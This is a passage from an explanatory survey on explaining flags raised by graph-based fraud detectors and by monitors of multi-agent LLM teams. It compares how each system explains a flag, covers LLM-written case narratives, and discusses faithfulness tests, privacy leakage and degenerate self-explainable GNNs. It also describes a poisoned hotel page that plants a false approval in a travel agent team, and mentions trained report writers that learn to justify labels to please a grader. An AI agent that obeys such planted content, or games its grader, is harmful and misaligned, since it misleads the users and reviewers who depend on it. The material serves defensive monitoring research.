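A reviewer can treat the origin CASPIAN names as a good first lead, but its full account of who did what was right in about half of cases at best. The test also covered only successful attacks. Each formula picks the agent with the highest value, so CASPIAN names an origin even when the alarm is false. The results don't show how convincing the explanation of a false alarm would look.

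### Asking a language model to diagnose the flag

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) separates detection from explanation completely. Its detector processes the log of a team's work as a sequence, without a graph network. It learns to reconstruct normal logs from a compressed version and flags any log it reconstructs badly. One part of the detector uses measurements such as running time and the number of tokens, and another uses the meaning of the agents' text.

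After a log is flagged, a language model reads it and either assigns it to a type of failure or marks it as benign. A second language model then names the agent that first caused the problem and describes how the failure developed. The classification step cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. The loss of true detections was sometimes substantial, though Solomon and colleagues describe it as slight. In one test with misinformation in the user's request, false positives fell from 27% to 7% of normal logs, while detection fell from 90% to 75% of faulty logs.

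The resulting text explains what may be wrong in the log, which isn't necessarily why the detector flagged it. The instructions for the two language models include the log but not the detector's reconstruction errors. If an unusually long running time caused the flag, the explanation might still cite a suspicious sentence. That sentence could help a reviewer decide the case, but an auditor shouldn't count it as a reason for the flag.

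Three experts rated a sample of explanations on whether they identified the failure, gave evidence and were complete, and the average score was 7.3 out of 10. The experts saw the correct type of failure with each explanation, so they could check it against a known answer, which a reviewer doesn't have. The classifier also put most cases of hallucination, poisoned memory and manipulated web content in the wrong category, so a reviewer may often receive a fluent explanation of the wrong failure.

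### Choosing an explanation for the reviewer's next step

None of these evaluations measured whether reviewers made better decisions. But the systems provide different leads, each with a weakness that a reviewer or engineer can check before acting on the lead.

| System | What it can help the reviewer find | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| XG-Guard | The part of a message to read | Does the agent's rank fall without the highlighted words? |
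| SentinelAgent | The message or tool call to open | Did the step fail the first check or only the second? |
| PropGuard | The agent, memory or tool to repair | Did the named source receive the same content from someone else? |
| CASPIAN | The agents and channels through which a problem spreads | Does the log show the content at the named origin before it appears elsewhere? |
| LumiMAS | A possible type of failure and the agent behind it | Does the log support the diagnosis, and what raised the detector's error? |

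For the travel team, a monitor could combine a word-level highlight with a search backwards through the log. The highlight would mark the claim that the traveller had approved the room. The search would find the first message containing that claim, and the tool result just before it would lead the reviewer to the hotel's page. The reviewer could then block the page, correct the search agent's result and let the summary agent continue.

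## Putting the reasons into words

A subgraph, a rule trace or a highlighted message still has to be turned into text that a reviewer can read in a few minutes. A language model can rewrite the explainer's output as prose, which starts from evidence about the classifier. It can also read the records around the flagged item and write its own account of the case, which may not use any evidence about the classifier.

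### Rewriting an explainer's output

*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4o to turn GNNExplainer's output into a short narrative. The prompt describes the dataset and gives the prediction, the seven most important features, and a subgraph of seven nodes with their features. Unlike a description, which only lists the important features and neighbours, a narrative in Cedro and Martens's sense also connects them through cause and effect. They expect this to make the explanation easier to understand and remember.

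Those added connections can also introduce errors. In one example, a GNN predicts that a basketball player earns more than the median salary. GNNExplainer gives an importance of 0.599 to the feature for playing as a small forward and 0.530 to height. The narrative adds that small forwards are versatile and often earn more, and that the player's average height may help with switching positions. Both reasons may be true of basketball, but neither is in GNNExplainer's output, and nothing shows that the GNN used them. The narrative also leaves out the feature with the highest importance, 0.615, which records whether the player is a power forward-center.

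The direction of an effect can get lost too. GNNExplainer's weights have no plus or minus sign, so a writer can't be sure which way a link moved the score. In the basketball example, one heavily weighted link leads to a player with a low salary. The narrative still presents the links as support for a high salary and treats this one as a sign of strong social ties.

Dao (2023), in *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, adds the missing signs. For each transaction, Dao's tool displays GNNExplainer's subgraph, a bar chart of Shapley values for features, another for links, and a table of the original records. It doesn't produce any text, so the analyst has to write the explanation. The analyst must read the link chart carefully, because it shows the effect of removing a link. A strongly negative value means the fraud score falls without the link, so the link counts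 as evidence of fraud.

A human writer can also add unsupported reasons. Dao links one flagged withdrawal to a takeover of the client's account, partly because the client had just made several quick payments to places such as Gabon. But the classifier did not flag a withdrawal by another client who had dealt with accounts in the United States and Anguilla, so unusual countries may have had nothing to do with the first flag. Dao acknowledges that the subgraph and the charts can conflict, and leaves the analyst to resolve this with knowledge of fraud. Such knowledge should make the text more plausible, but only running the classifier again can show which reading is faithful.

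### Letting a language model explore the graph

The system in *FRACTION* writes a report about an item, such as an online review, after searching the records of its neighbours. It works in three steps:

1. The system receives the item's record, its risk label and a list of direct neighbours. For each neighbour, the list gives the relation, such as "same user", and the first 220 characters of the record.
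2. A language model picks neighbours that look relevant and requests their length, a shortened text or the full text. It can open up to 100 of them over ten turns.
3. When the model judges the evidence sufficient or runs out of turns, it writes a report. The report has a summary, sections on the item's text, its other features and its neighbours, and an overall assessment.

A report written this way can compare the wording of two reviews by the same user, which a list of importance scores can't do. When the researchers replaced the search with a single fixed selection of graph data, quality fell more than with any other change they tested.

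To train the system, the researchers had a large model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, search the graph and write reports for known cases. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the results from 1 to 5 on five criteria, combined as follows:

total = 0.35 × faithfulness + 0.25 × graph grounding + 0.25 × helpfulness + 0.10 × consistency + 0.05 × conciseness

ByteDance supplied the weights, based on its experts' preferences. Here "faithfulness" means that the records support the claims, and "consistency" means that the report agrees with the risk label. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, then learned from the searches and reports that scored at least 4.

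The researchers tested the smaller model on 400 items from each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Total score | Best other method | Support in the records | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpReviews | Reviews of services | 3.71 | 2.69 | 3.25 | 4.92 |
| AmazonVideo | Product reviews | 4.17 | 2.56 | 4.22 | 4.96 |
| AdGov | Companies that advertise | 4.10 | 3.03 | 4.01 | 4.91 |

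The lead over other methods is large, but GPT-5.5 both selected the training examples and graded the test reports. Some of the lead may therefore come from learning to write reports that GPT-5.5 grades highly. The researchers compared its grades with human grades for only 20 reports from each of the review datasets, and for none from AdGov.

The labels also call for some caution. In AmazonVideo, a review counts as risky if it has at least one vote and fewer than half of its votes are "helpful". A report may therefore present such a review as fraudulent when the label shows only that most voters did not find it helpful.

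### Arguing for a known verdict

The last two columns of the table point to the main difficulty. On YelpReviews, the reports almost always agreed with the label, but the records supported their claims much less well. The system is given the label at the start and has to justify it. The experiment doesn't include a detector, so the reports can't show why one raised a flag.

The diagnoses that LumiMAS generates for teams of agents have the same limit. Given account A's record and the label "risky", such a system might base its report on two buyers' complaints about late deliveries, even though the classifier flagged the account because of a card and a device.

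The grading formula makes this worse when the label is wrong. A report that scores 4 on every other criterion gets a total of 4.1 if it fully agrees with the label (5 for consistency) and 3.7 if it contradicts it (1 for consistency). Only the agreeing report enters the training data. The system therefore learns to justify labels even when they are wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help.

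Withholding the label removes that pressure but doesn't connect the text to the detector. Pirmorad (2025), in *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection*, gave GPT-4o the transfers around a transaction and asked for a verdict with reasons. The model was right in 63.7% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. Newer models would probably do better, but their reasons would still explain their own verdicts rather than the detector's.

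The text can be more closely connected to the classifier's score if it is part of the classifier's input. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes its reasoning about each node, and a GNN then predicts fraud from that reasoning combined with the node's own text. The reasoning can influence the score, but the original text and the neighbours can too, so a reviewer still can't assume that the stated reasons were decisive. Li and colleagues also found that large models without special training often wrote reasoning that contradicted the correct label. A reviewer could take such a disagreement as a reason to look again, but a system that starts from the label would hide it.

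A summary written to support a known label can still pick out the few relevant passages among a hundred neighbouring records, or help a reviewer write up a case after confirming the flag. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on written narratives for alerts about money mules, people who move criminal money through their accounts. Three analysts used the narratives for a month and said they reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. This feedback comes from a small team and is not a measurement of their decisions. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) considers it unclear whether an agent that investigates cases and writes up its verdict improves decisions beyond the underlying classifier.

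The summary needs its own label above the text, where the reviewer will see it. For account A, the label could read: "A language model wrote this summary after the account was flagged, and its input included the flag. The summary collects records that may matter to the case. It does not show why the classifier raised the flag." The evidence from deletion tests belongs under a separate heading.

The system can write a report for either label, so a team can also run it twice, once with "risky" and once with "not risky". If the defence of account A is as convincing as the accusation, the reviewer knows not to give much weight to either, though the records listed in both reports may still be worth opening.

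### What readers prefer

Two studies found that people preferred text explanations to graphs. For *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations, each pair made up of a text and a subgraph, and chose the one that better conveyed the model's reasoning. Participants chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it in most of their comparisons.

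The preference was weakest for a pair in which the researchers had deliberately chosen a small, simple subgraph. The split there was 36 to 24, a difference that could be due to chance. A reviewer of account A, whose relevant evidence is one card and one device, may also manage well with a drawing. The study's explanations described how a model recognises a whole class of nodes, and none of its datasets concerned fraud or safety.

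Cedro and Martens surveyed 15 academic researchers in machine learning and five practitioners from industry. Each participant saw explanations of a salary prediction and a film rating in three formats and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Question | Subgraph and importance scores | Narrative | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Satisfying | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
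| Suitable for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Increased trust | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gave insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Increased confidence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Likely to use | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The narrative alone had a statistically significant lead over the graph in the first four rows, while the combination led in all eight. Nineteen of the 20 participants called narratives a useful addition. These results favour adding text next to the graph over replacing the graph with text. Keeping both also lets a reader compare them.

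Neither survey asked participants to find errors or decide a case. Higher ratings for convincingness are an improvement only if the text is correct. The narrative about the basketball player would presumably be just as convincing if the GNN had ignored the player's height. Cedro and Martens themselves warn that the text may contain invented content, and they call for quantitative tests.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on taste. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model would do in a slightly different case. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. For account A, an observer could predict whether the model would still flag it without the address. Someone who had read a fluent paragraph attributing the flag to the address would probably say no and be wrong. *Operational Evidence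 Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) asks for broader tests of generated case files, covering completeness, fidelity to the evidence, usefulness to analysts, and the risk that analysts rely on the text too much.

### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Whoever or whatever wrote the paragraph, a team can check it before it reaches a reviewer:

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false. "It used the same card as two banned accounts" contains a claim about the card, one about the number of accounts and one about the bans.
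2. Match each claim to a node, a link or a value in the saved copy of the graph. Strike out any claim without a match.
3. If the text presents a fact as a reason for the flag, remove the evidence for it and run the classifier again. Remove pieces of evidence together as well as singly.
4. Look for omissions. Compare the text with the links that lowered or raised the score most, and with any news about the case.

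The matching step can catch errors that sound professional. In a sample output in Pirmorad's paper, GPT-4o identifies "fan-out", a pattern in which one account sends money to many others, but its explanation describes repeated transfers from one account to just one other. A program that counts the recipients would reject the fan-out claim.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) builds similar safeguards into the writing itself. The language model has to cite its evidence and list separately what supports an alert, what contradicts it and what is missing. The system then makes small, plausible changes to the evidence and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. For account A, an engineer could remove the ban on account B and generate the text again. If the new version still called B a banned account, the language model would not be basing its text on the records.

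Here is a bad paragraph about account A, using the invented data from the reviewer's form:

> Account A belongs to a repeat offender who is evading a ban. It used the same payment card as two banned accounts, and its address is typical of organised fraud. The model assigns an 85% probability that the account is fraudulent.

| Claim | Match in the records | Effect on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
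| The owner is evading a ban | No record shows that one person uses both A and C | Deletion can't test this | Strike out |
| Two banned accounts used the card | Only account B did, and its ban has ended | Without the card, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.71 | Correct the number and the ban |
| The address is typical of organised fraud | The address exists, but no record connects it with fraud | None | Strike out |
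| The model is 85% certain | The score is 0.85, but reviewers confirmed 62% of similar flags | Not applicable | Replace with the 62% |

The paragraph also omits the shared device, which affects the score more than the card does. Checking the existing sentences would never reveal this, so searching for omissions has to be a separate step.

A better paragraph makes smaller claims:

> The classifier gave account A a score of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.5. Accounts A and B paid with the card ending in 4417 (P1, P2). Accounts A and C logged in on device D7 (L1, L2). The score is 0.71 without the card, 0.66 without the device and 0.18 without both. The marketplace lifted the ban on B after the flag, and with that change the score is 0.72. Account C is still banned. The records do not show whether one person uses both A and C.

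The two shared items appear in the payment and login records, and the deletion tests confirm that they influenced the score. When the classifier receives only these items, the score is 0.81, so the paragraph covers most of what raised the flag. No single record matches the last sentence, so someone has to check it by searching the places where evidence of a common owner would appear, such as identity documents and login times.

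This paragraph is dull, and a program could produce it by inserting database values into fixed sentences. That is probably safer than using a language model when the evidence consists of cards, devices and transfers. A language model is more valuable when the evidence is itself text, such as reviews or messages between agents, and each summary should then cite the passage it summarises.

Some true claims pass the matching step but fail the deletion test. Suppose account A also received two complaints about late deliveries, and deleting them doesn't change the score. The reviewer may still want to know about the complaints, so the writer can keep them under "other facts about the case", but not in a sentence that begins "The classifier flagged this account because".

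### Protecting other people in the graph

The better paragraph is for the reviewer only, since it describes accounts B and C. Removing their owners' names before sending it to the holder of account A may not hide who they are. If that holder shares a card with only one relative, they will know who B is.

Explanations can expose links even when they consist only of numbers. In *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026) imagine an attacker who obtains explanations for about half of the nodes in a graph. Each explanation is a list of scores showing how important each of a node's features is. The organisation has protected the scores with differential privacy, which adds random noise. A smaller "privacy budget" ε means more noise.

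For the attack, Sahoo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind that generates images by gradually removing noise, to reconstruct the links from the noisy scores. With a budget of 5, the attack's AUROC for telling real links from unconnected pairs exceeded 0.7 on five of seven datasets. On a network of scientific citations, it reached 0.897 with explanations from GNNExplainer, while an older method that ignores the noise scored 0.510, barely better than guessing.

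Sahoo and colleagues conclude that meaningful protection requires a budget of 0.5 or less, well below what they describe as typical. That much noise would probably also make an explanation less useful to its reader. Changing the explainer isn't a reliable remedy. In the citation network, GNNExplainer revealed more than a gradient method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. In a graph of films, with the same type of GNN, the gradient method revealed far more (0.819 against 0.483).

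The experiments did not involve a fraud graph, and the attack needs numerical explanations for many nodes. One written notice gives an attacker much less material, but it can reveal a link directly, so the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct it. A fraudster with 50 accounts could also collect 50 notices and work out which shared cards and devices the marketplace had detected. An organisation should therefore check what its notices reveal in combination as well as individually.

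Suppose the reviewer compares the login dates, concludes that one person uses both A and C, and suspends account A. The notice still has to give the reasons the law requires, but it can leave out much of the reviewer's file.

| In the reviewer's file | What to tell the holder of account A | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Card shared with account B | Nothing, because the decision no longer depends on it | That B exists, was banned and won an appeal |
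| Device shared with account C | The date of the holder's own login, the type of phone, and that a banned account also used it | C's name, its other activity and the reason for its ban |
| Clause 4.2 | The rule, why the marketplace thinks it applies, and how to appeal | Nothing |
| Score and deletion tests | That an automated system helped to detect the account | The threshold and the effect of each link, unless the law requires them |

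If the holder bought the phone from a neighbour, they can still infer from the notice that the neighbour may have been banned. A vaguer notice would protect the neighbour, but the holder couldn't answer it. The reviewer can reduce the problem by asking the holder, before any suspension, when they got the phone and whether anyone else uses it. These questions don't mention a ban, and a receipt from a second-hand shop might settle the case.

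## When the highlighted part of the graph is not the reason

Careful wording can't fix an explanation that highlights the wrong evidence. Self-explainable GNNs can give correct answers while highlighting nodes that are irrelevant to the question, even though they were designed to prevent this by making the explanation a step in the prediction.

### Predicting from a selection

The extractor of a self-explainable GNN is usually a GNN itself. It takes the whole graph as input and gives each node or link a relevance score between 0 and 1. Some designs keep everything above a cut-off as the explanation, while others keep a fixed share of the graph. The classifier, a second GNN, then predicts the answer from what is left.

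Engineers train the two parts together. The training rewards correct answers and usually penalises large explanations, but the extractor gets no labels showing which nodes are the right reasons.

This design does not guarantee faithfulness, because the card and the device may not be the reason for the classifier's answer even if it receives nothing else. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test whether such explanations are faithful. They gave several models only their own explanations and recorded how often a right answer became wrong or a wrong one right. GISST, a model that penalises large explanations, did worse than random selection on one dataset of molecules, where this happened with 29% of the molecules, compared with 21% for random subgraphs of the same size. On a synthetic dataset it did better than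 random selection, with 14% against 32%. The results also varied widely between runs.

The guarantee fails because the extractor processes the whole graph before it selects any nodes. It can compute a prediction itself and encode it in the nodes it passes to the classifier.

### How a violet node can mean "yes"

In their 2026 paper, Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this with graphs of red and blue nodes. Each graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node. The task is to decide whether the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. Since the green and violet nodes occur in every graph, their presence reveals nothing about the answer. A model can use them all the same:

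- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "yes" if it receives the violet node and "no" if it receives the green one.

In a graph with five blue nodes, three red, one green and one violet, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier correctly answers "yes". If one blue node turns red, there are four of each, so the extractor selects the green node and the classifier correctly answers "no". The model is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate because they encode the answer without showing how the model worked it out.

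The code is also arbitrary, because the answers stay the same if both parts of the model swap the meanings of green and violet. Two equally accurate models can therefore highlight different nodes in the same graph, and neither choice gives any information about the colours that matter.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that training can favour this kind of model. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

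- A fixed rule determines the correct answer for every graph.
- Every graph contains an "anchor set", which has one node for each possible answer.
- The extractor is "hard", meaning that it scores each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant, with nothing in between.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

Under these conditions, a model can reach the lowest possible expected loss with an extractor that selects the anchor node for the correct answer and a classifier that maps that node back to the answer. The theorem covers five designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

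The calculation is simplest for SMGNN, whose loss is roughly

prediction error + λ × (sum of the relevance scores) / (number of nodes) + penalty for scores between 0 and 1

In the ten-node graph above, selecting the violet node gives no prediction error and no intermediate scores, so the loss is λ/10, the lowest possible for an explanation with at least one node. Showing four of the blue nodes would be more informative, because they outnumber the three red ones whatever else is in the graph, but the loss would be 4λ/10. The loss measures only accuracy and size, so minimizing it selects the violet node.

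The theorem shows that degenerate solutions exist and that no other solution has a lower loss, but not that training will find one. The extractor must also be powerful enough to work out the answer by itself.

Hiding the green and violet nodes from the extractor might not help. An extension of the theorem allows the anchors to be larger subgraphs, which can differ from graph to graph. The extractor only has to sort these subgraphs into groups, one for each answer, so that every graph contains a member of the right group. If the subgraphs are no larger than the true reason, the expected loss is no higher than with the true reason.

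Azzolin and colleagues say the problem also affects models that classify single nodes, such as accounts. Suppose every account on the marketplace is linked to a country and a currency. An extractor could detect the bans on accounts B and C, then select account A's country as its code for "risky". The reviewer would see the country highlighted, but not the shared card and device, and might look for something suspicious about the holder's nationality.

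### What trained models highlighted

To test whether this happens in practice, Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs with their usual losses. SMGNN penalises the size of the explanation. GSAT keeps each node with some probability and penalises departures of that probability from a baseline. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and the theorem does not cover it. The researchers chose settings that favoured small explanations for SMGNN and DIR, and used the standard settings for GSAT.

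| Task | Model | Accuracy | What the model highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blue nodes than red? | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes |
| More blue nodes than red? | DIR | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes |
| Which handwritten digit? | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background pixels |
| Which handwritten digit? | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit |
| Positive or negative text? | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words |
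| Positive or negative text? | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |
| Positive or negative text? | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole text |
| Does the molecule cause mutations? | GSAT | 80.6% | Single atoms that reveal little about the answer |
| Does the molecule cause mutations? | SMGNN | 77.9% | Single atoms that reveal little about the answer |

The last column describes examples the researchers inspected, so it doesn't show how often each pattern occurred. They also ran an automatic test of faithfulness, and its results matched what they saw.

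The green and violet nodes are the clearest failure, since they can't help with the task. The punctuation is nearly as clear a failure, because the researchers gave every text one comma and one full stop with fixed features, which carried no information about the surrounding words. The common words are harder to judge. Their features came from a language model that takes context into account, so a word like "the" may have carried information about the sentiment, just as a comma can in XG-Guard's highlights. The classifier would then have had good reason to use the word, but a reader couldn't see that reason.

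DIR can remain accurate even when its explanations contain very few of a graph's nodes. When the researchers cut the share of nodes it kept from 50% to 1% for the coloured graphs and from 60% to 10% for the texts, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points in each case. On digits and molecules, DIR was too inaccurate at these small shares for its explanations to be worth studying.

SMGNN highlighted sensible words in texts but the background in images, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. GSAT highlighted the digits in images, but in texts it avoided omissions only by highlighting everything, which would not save a reviewer any reading. According to Azzolin and colleagues, the outcome depends partly on chance during training, and engineers have little control over it.

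People who control a model's training can also make it produce misleading explanations deliberately, often with little loss of accuracy.

Text researchers have proposed several remedies, and Azzolin and colleagues explain why these may not work for graphs. One is to train a second predictor to guess the answer from everything the extractor left out, and to penalise the extractor if the guess is right. The penalty leads the extractor to include the real evidence, but also irrelevant material that correlates with the answer. DIR uses a similar idea and still highlighted green and violet nodes. Another remedy is to have the extractor and the classifier share one network. GSAT already does this and still highlighted uninformative atoms.

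A third remedy trains the classifier on random selections, so that it learns to judge the evidence itself and can't rely on a code. When the answer depends on a count, however, some of these training examples can be wrong. If a random selection removes three of the five blue nodes, the three red nodes become the majority, but the training data still gives the answer as "yes".

### Counts, absences and missing causes

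An explanation can leave out the reason for a flag even when the model doesn't use subgraphs as an arbitrary code for its answers. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* rules out such codes by analysing models whose classifier gives the right answer for any subgraph it receives. If such a model is perfectly accurate and its extractor is hard, meaning it either keeps or drops each part of the graph, the loss is lowest exactly when each explanation is the smallest subgraph that produces the same answer as the full graph. This holds for several common designs, including GSAT and GISST.

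In the ten-node graph, the smallest such subgraph is a single blue node, because one blue node outnumbers zero red ones. The node is relevant, but many graphs with a red majority also contain a blue node. The real reason is that the graph has five blue nodes and only three red ones, and no small subgraph can show this comparison. Explanations of fraud classifiers may have the same problem if the classifiers rely on the number of accounts that share a device, or on the proportion of a seller's buyers who asked for a refund.

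Absences are even harder to highlight. Suppose a classifier flags a company's log if any record in it has no links. The log contains a payment linked to its approval and a second payment with no links. A reviewer would expect the explanation to show the second payment. But each of the three records has no links when taken alone, so each would still be flagged. The model could highlight the approved payment or its approval and still satisfy its training objective.

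Smallest explanations can also make different classifiers look alike. One classifier might accept every graph with at least one link, while another accepts only graphs in which every node has a link. Whenever both accept a graph, the smallest explanation for either is a single link. An auditor who collected the explanations for all such graphs couldn't tell the two classifiers apart. But only the first would accept the log with the unapproved payment.

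Finally, a smallest explanation leaves out causes when there is more than one. If a graph has several links, any one of them is enough for the first of these classifiers to accept it. The explanation shows only one link, which isn't necessary for the decision because the classifier would still accept the graph without it. Similarly, if the card and the device are each enough to flag account A, the training objective of a self-explainable GNN favors showing only one of them, as GNNExplainer's objective does.

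Small subgraphs work well as explanations when the answer depends on whether a certain pattern is present, such as a ring of transfers. The ring is enough for a flag, whatever other transfers are added. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that, for tasks of this kind, the smallest explanation of a positive answer is always a "prime implicant" explanation, meaning that the answer stays the same whichever other parts of the graph are present, and no part of the explanation is unnecessary.

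For other tasks, one could require prime implicant explanations, such as the four blue nodes in the ten-node graph, and accept that they are larger. But these explanations can grow with the graph. For example, an explanation showing that every record in a log has a link must include enough links to touch every record. Finding such explanations can also mean checking the model's answer on every possible subgraph, which takes far too long for graphs of realistic size.

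### Explanations that change from run to run

A weaker size penalty lets the extractor include a second cause, but also links that don't matter. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) identifies these redundant links as the reason models that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training can explain the same case differently. The models include much the same useful links, but each adds its own irrelevant ones.

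Engineers often choose the strength of the penalty by measuring accuracy on held-out cases. This tends to leave the penalty too weak, since irrelevant links may barely reduce accuracy. The choice is harder because a penalty that suits one graph can be too weak for another. Tai and colleagues find redundancy difficult to eliminate. To address it, they train several models and give less weight to links on which the models disagree. With five models, this takes about five times as much computation. It also changes what the explanation describes. If one model raised the flag because of a link that the other four ignore, the combined explanation may play down that link.

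An explanation can change even within a single model. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran models a second time on their own explanations. A model that had found the relevant part of the graph should select the same part again, but the models often dropped some links or added others. On datasets with known correct explanations, most of the links that changed were unimportant.

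*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes to message passing. The extractor scores a link from the representations of the nodes at its ends, which depend on messages from neighbouring nodes. In the second run, the neighbours' links carry the weights from the first explanation, so the messages differ and the scores can change. Links that the model has learned to recognise as important or unimportant keep their scores. The researchers propose that the model has learned nothing definite about the remaining links, so their scores change with the messages.

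One test of this idea varied the size penalty in SMGNN on synthetic graphs. With a weak penalty, the scores of important links were largely stable. As the penalty grew, these scores became increasingly sensitive to changes around the links, and at the strongest setting they were more sensitive than the scores of unimportant links. Accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%. A strong penalty can therefore damage both the explanation and the prediction, while a weak one fills the explanation with noise.

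A single model can be repaired in two ways. The first is to continue training it with an extra penalty for differences between the two runs. Tai and colleagues show examples in which five separately trained models agreed more closely after this treatment and highlighted fewer irrelevant structures.

The second repair, called self-denoising, needs no further training. It runs the model twice and lowers the score of each link that changed:

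new score = first score × (1 − η × change between the runs), or 0 if this is negative

Here η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the first run gives account A's link to the card a score of 0.80 and the link to the address 0.85. In the second run, the card gets 0.78 and the address 0.45. With η = 1, the corrected scores are 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.78 for the card and 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51 for the address, so the card now ranks first.

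Tai and colleagues tested self-denoising on four designs and four datasets. In all 16 combinations, it brought the ranking of links closer to the known correct explanation. The largest gain in AUROC was from 83.5% to 87.4%. The method required only 4–6% more computing. Combining it with the ensemble of several models worked better than using the ensemble alone.

These gains are mainly in plausibility, because the researchers measured them against explanations that people consider correct. The results for faithfulness were mixed, and some combinations made it worse. This may be because the correction changes the explanation after the model has made its prediction. If the address scored 0.85 when the model flagged account A, it may have contributed to the flag, and displaying a lower score would hide this. The engineer should run the classifier again on the corrected explanation and show the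 reviewer both that result and the original one.

Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either. If the colour-counting model receives only the green node, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes, which is a tie, so it selects the green node again. The explanation is stable, but it doesn't show why the model gave its original answer.

### A separate channel for counts

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes to stop forcing every reason into a subgraph. Its dual-channel GNN makes two predictions and combines them:

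answer = combine( graph channel, rule channel )

The graph channel is an ordinary self-explainable GNN that detects patterns of links. The rule channel adds up each feature across all the nodes, multiplies each total by a learned weight and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A small network then combines the two channels, and its training favors leaving out a channel that isn't needed.

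The ten-node graph has five blue nodes and three red ones. Weighting the colour totals by 1 for blue, −1 for red and 0 for the other colours gives 5 − 3 = 2. A positive result means a blue majority. The explanation can then read "five blue nodes against three red", which any reader can check by counting.

The researchers tested the design on three synthetic tasks. The table shows the results for the version that uses SMGNN as its graph channel. Switching off one channel at a time shows whether the model depended on it.

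| Task | SMGNN alone | Dual-channel | Without the rule channel | Without the graph channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two colours is more frequent? | 99% | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Are there at least two red nodes and a cycle? | 95% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Which shape does the graph contain? | 93% | 93% | 93% | 34% |

The model used the rule channel for colours, the graph channel for shapes, and both for the mixed task. In the mixed task, the rule channel learned to check for two red nodes. This left the graph channel to detect the cycle, and its explanations became smaller and clearer.

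The separation often helped with unfamiliar graphs too. When the researchers changed the size or structure of the graphs in the mixed task, the separation raised accuracy from SMGNN's 55% to 93% in one test and from 75% to 98% in the other. For shapes, it raised accuracy from 65% to 82% in one test but lowered it from 62% to 43% in the other.

On five real datasets, the dual-channel models performed about as well as the originals and sometimes showed that the links hardly mattered. For texts, the versions based on GSAT and SMGNN used only the rule channel. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, a simple rule about the number of atoms was enough for a perfect score. The model had only learned to measure size, so an explanation that highlighted a few atoms might have led a chemist to look for a meaningful structure.

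On some datasets, models with this design that had different random starts ended up using different channels and were equally accurate, so the form of the explanation can still depend on chance. The tested rule channel can only add up features, and it can't detect a missing approval unless engineers give each payment a feature that records whether it has one. They would have to anticipate such reasons, much as they choose the predicates for a guardrail. The graph channel is still an ordinary self-explainable GNN, and the design doesn't prevent it from highlighting a green node as a code, so engineers have to test its explanations as they would any other model's.

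## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Engineers usually test whether an explanation is necessary and sufficient by changing the graph and rerunning the classifier. Researchers turned these two tests into scores called fidelity, and many newer measures of faithfulness are variants of those scores.

### Two fidelity scores for account A

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions, which average over many cases. For a single flag, with f as the classifier's score, G as the full graph and R as the highlighted part, they become

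Fid+ = f(G) − f(G without R)

Fid− = f(G) − f(R alone)

An explanation should have a high Fid+, which measures necessity, and a low Fid−, which measures sufficiency. In the simpler version of account A, the score is 0.85 with all the evidence, 0.80 with only the card or only the device, and 0.10 with neither. The address has no effect.

| Highlighted evidence | Fid+ | Fid− | What the reviewer can conclude |
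|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 | The card is enough for a flag, but so is something else. |
| Card and device | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 | 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 | The flag depends on this evidence and needs nothing more. |
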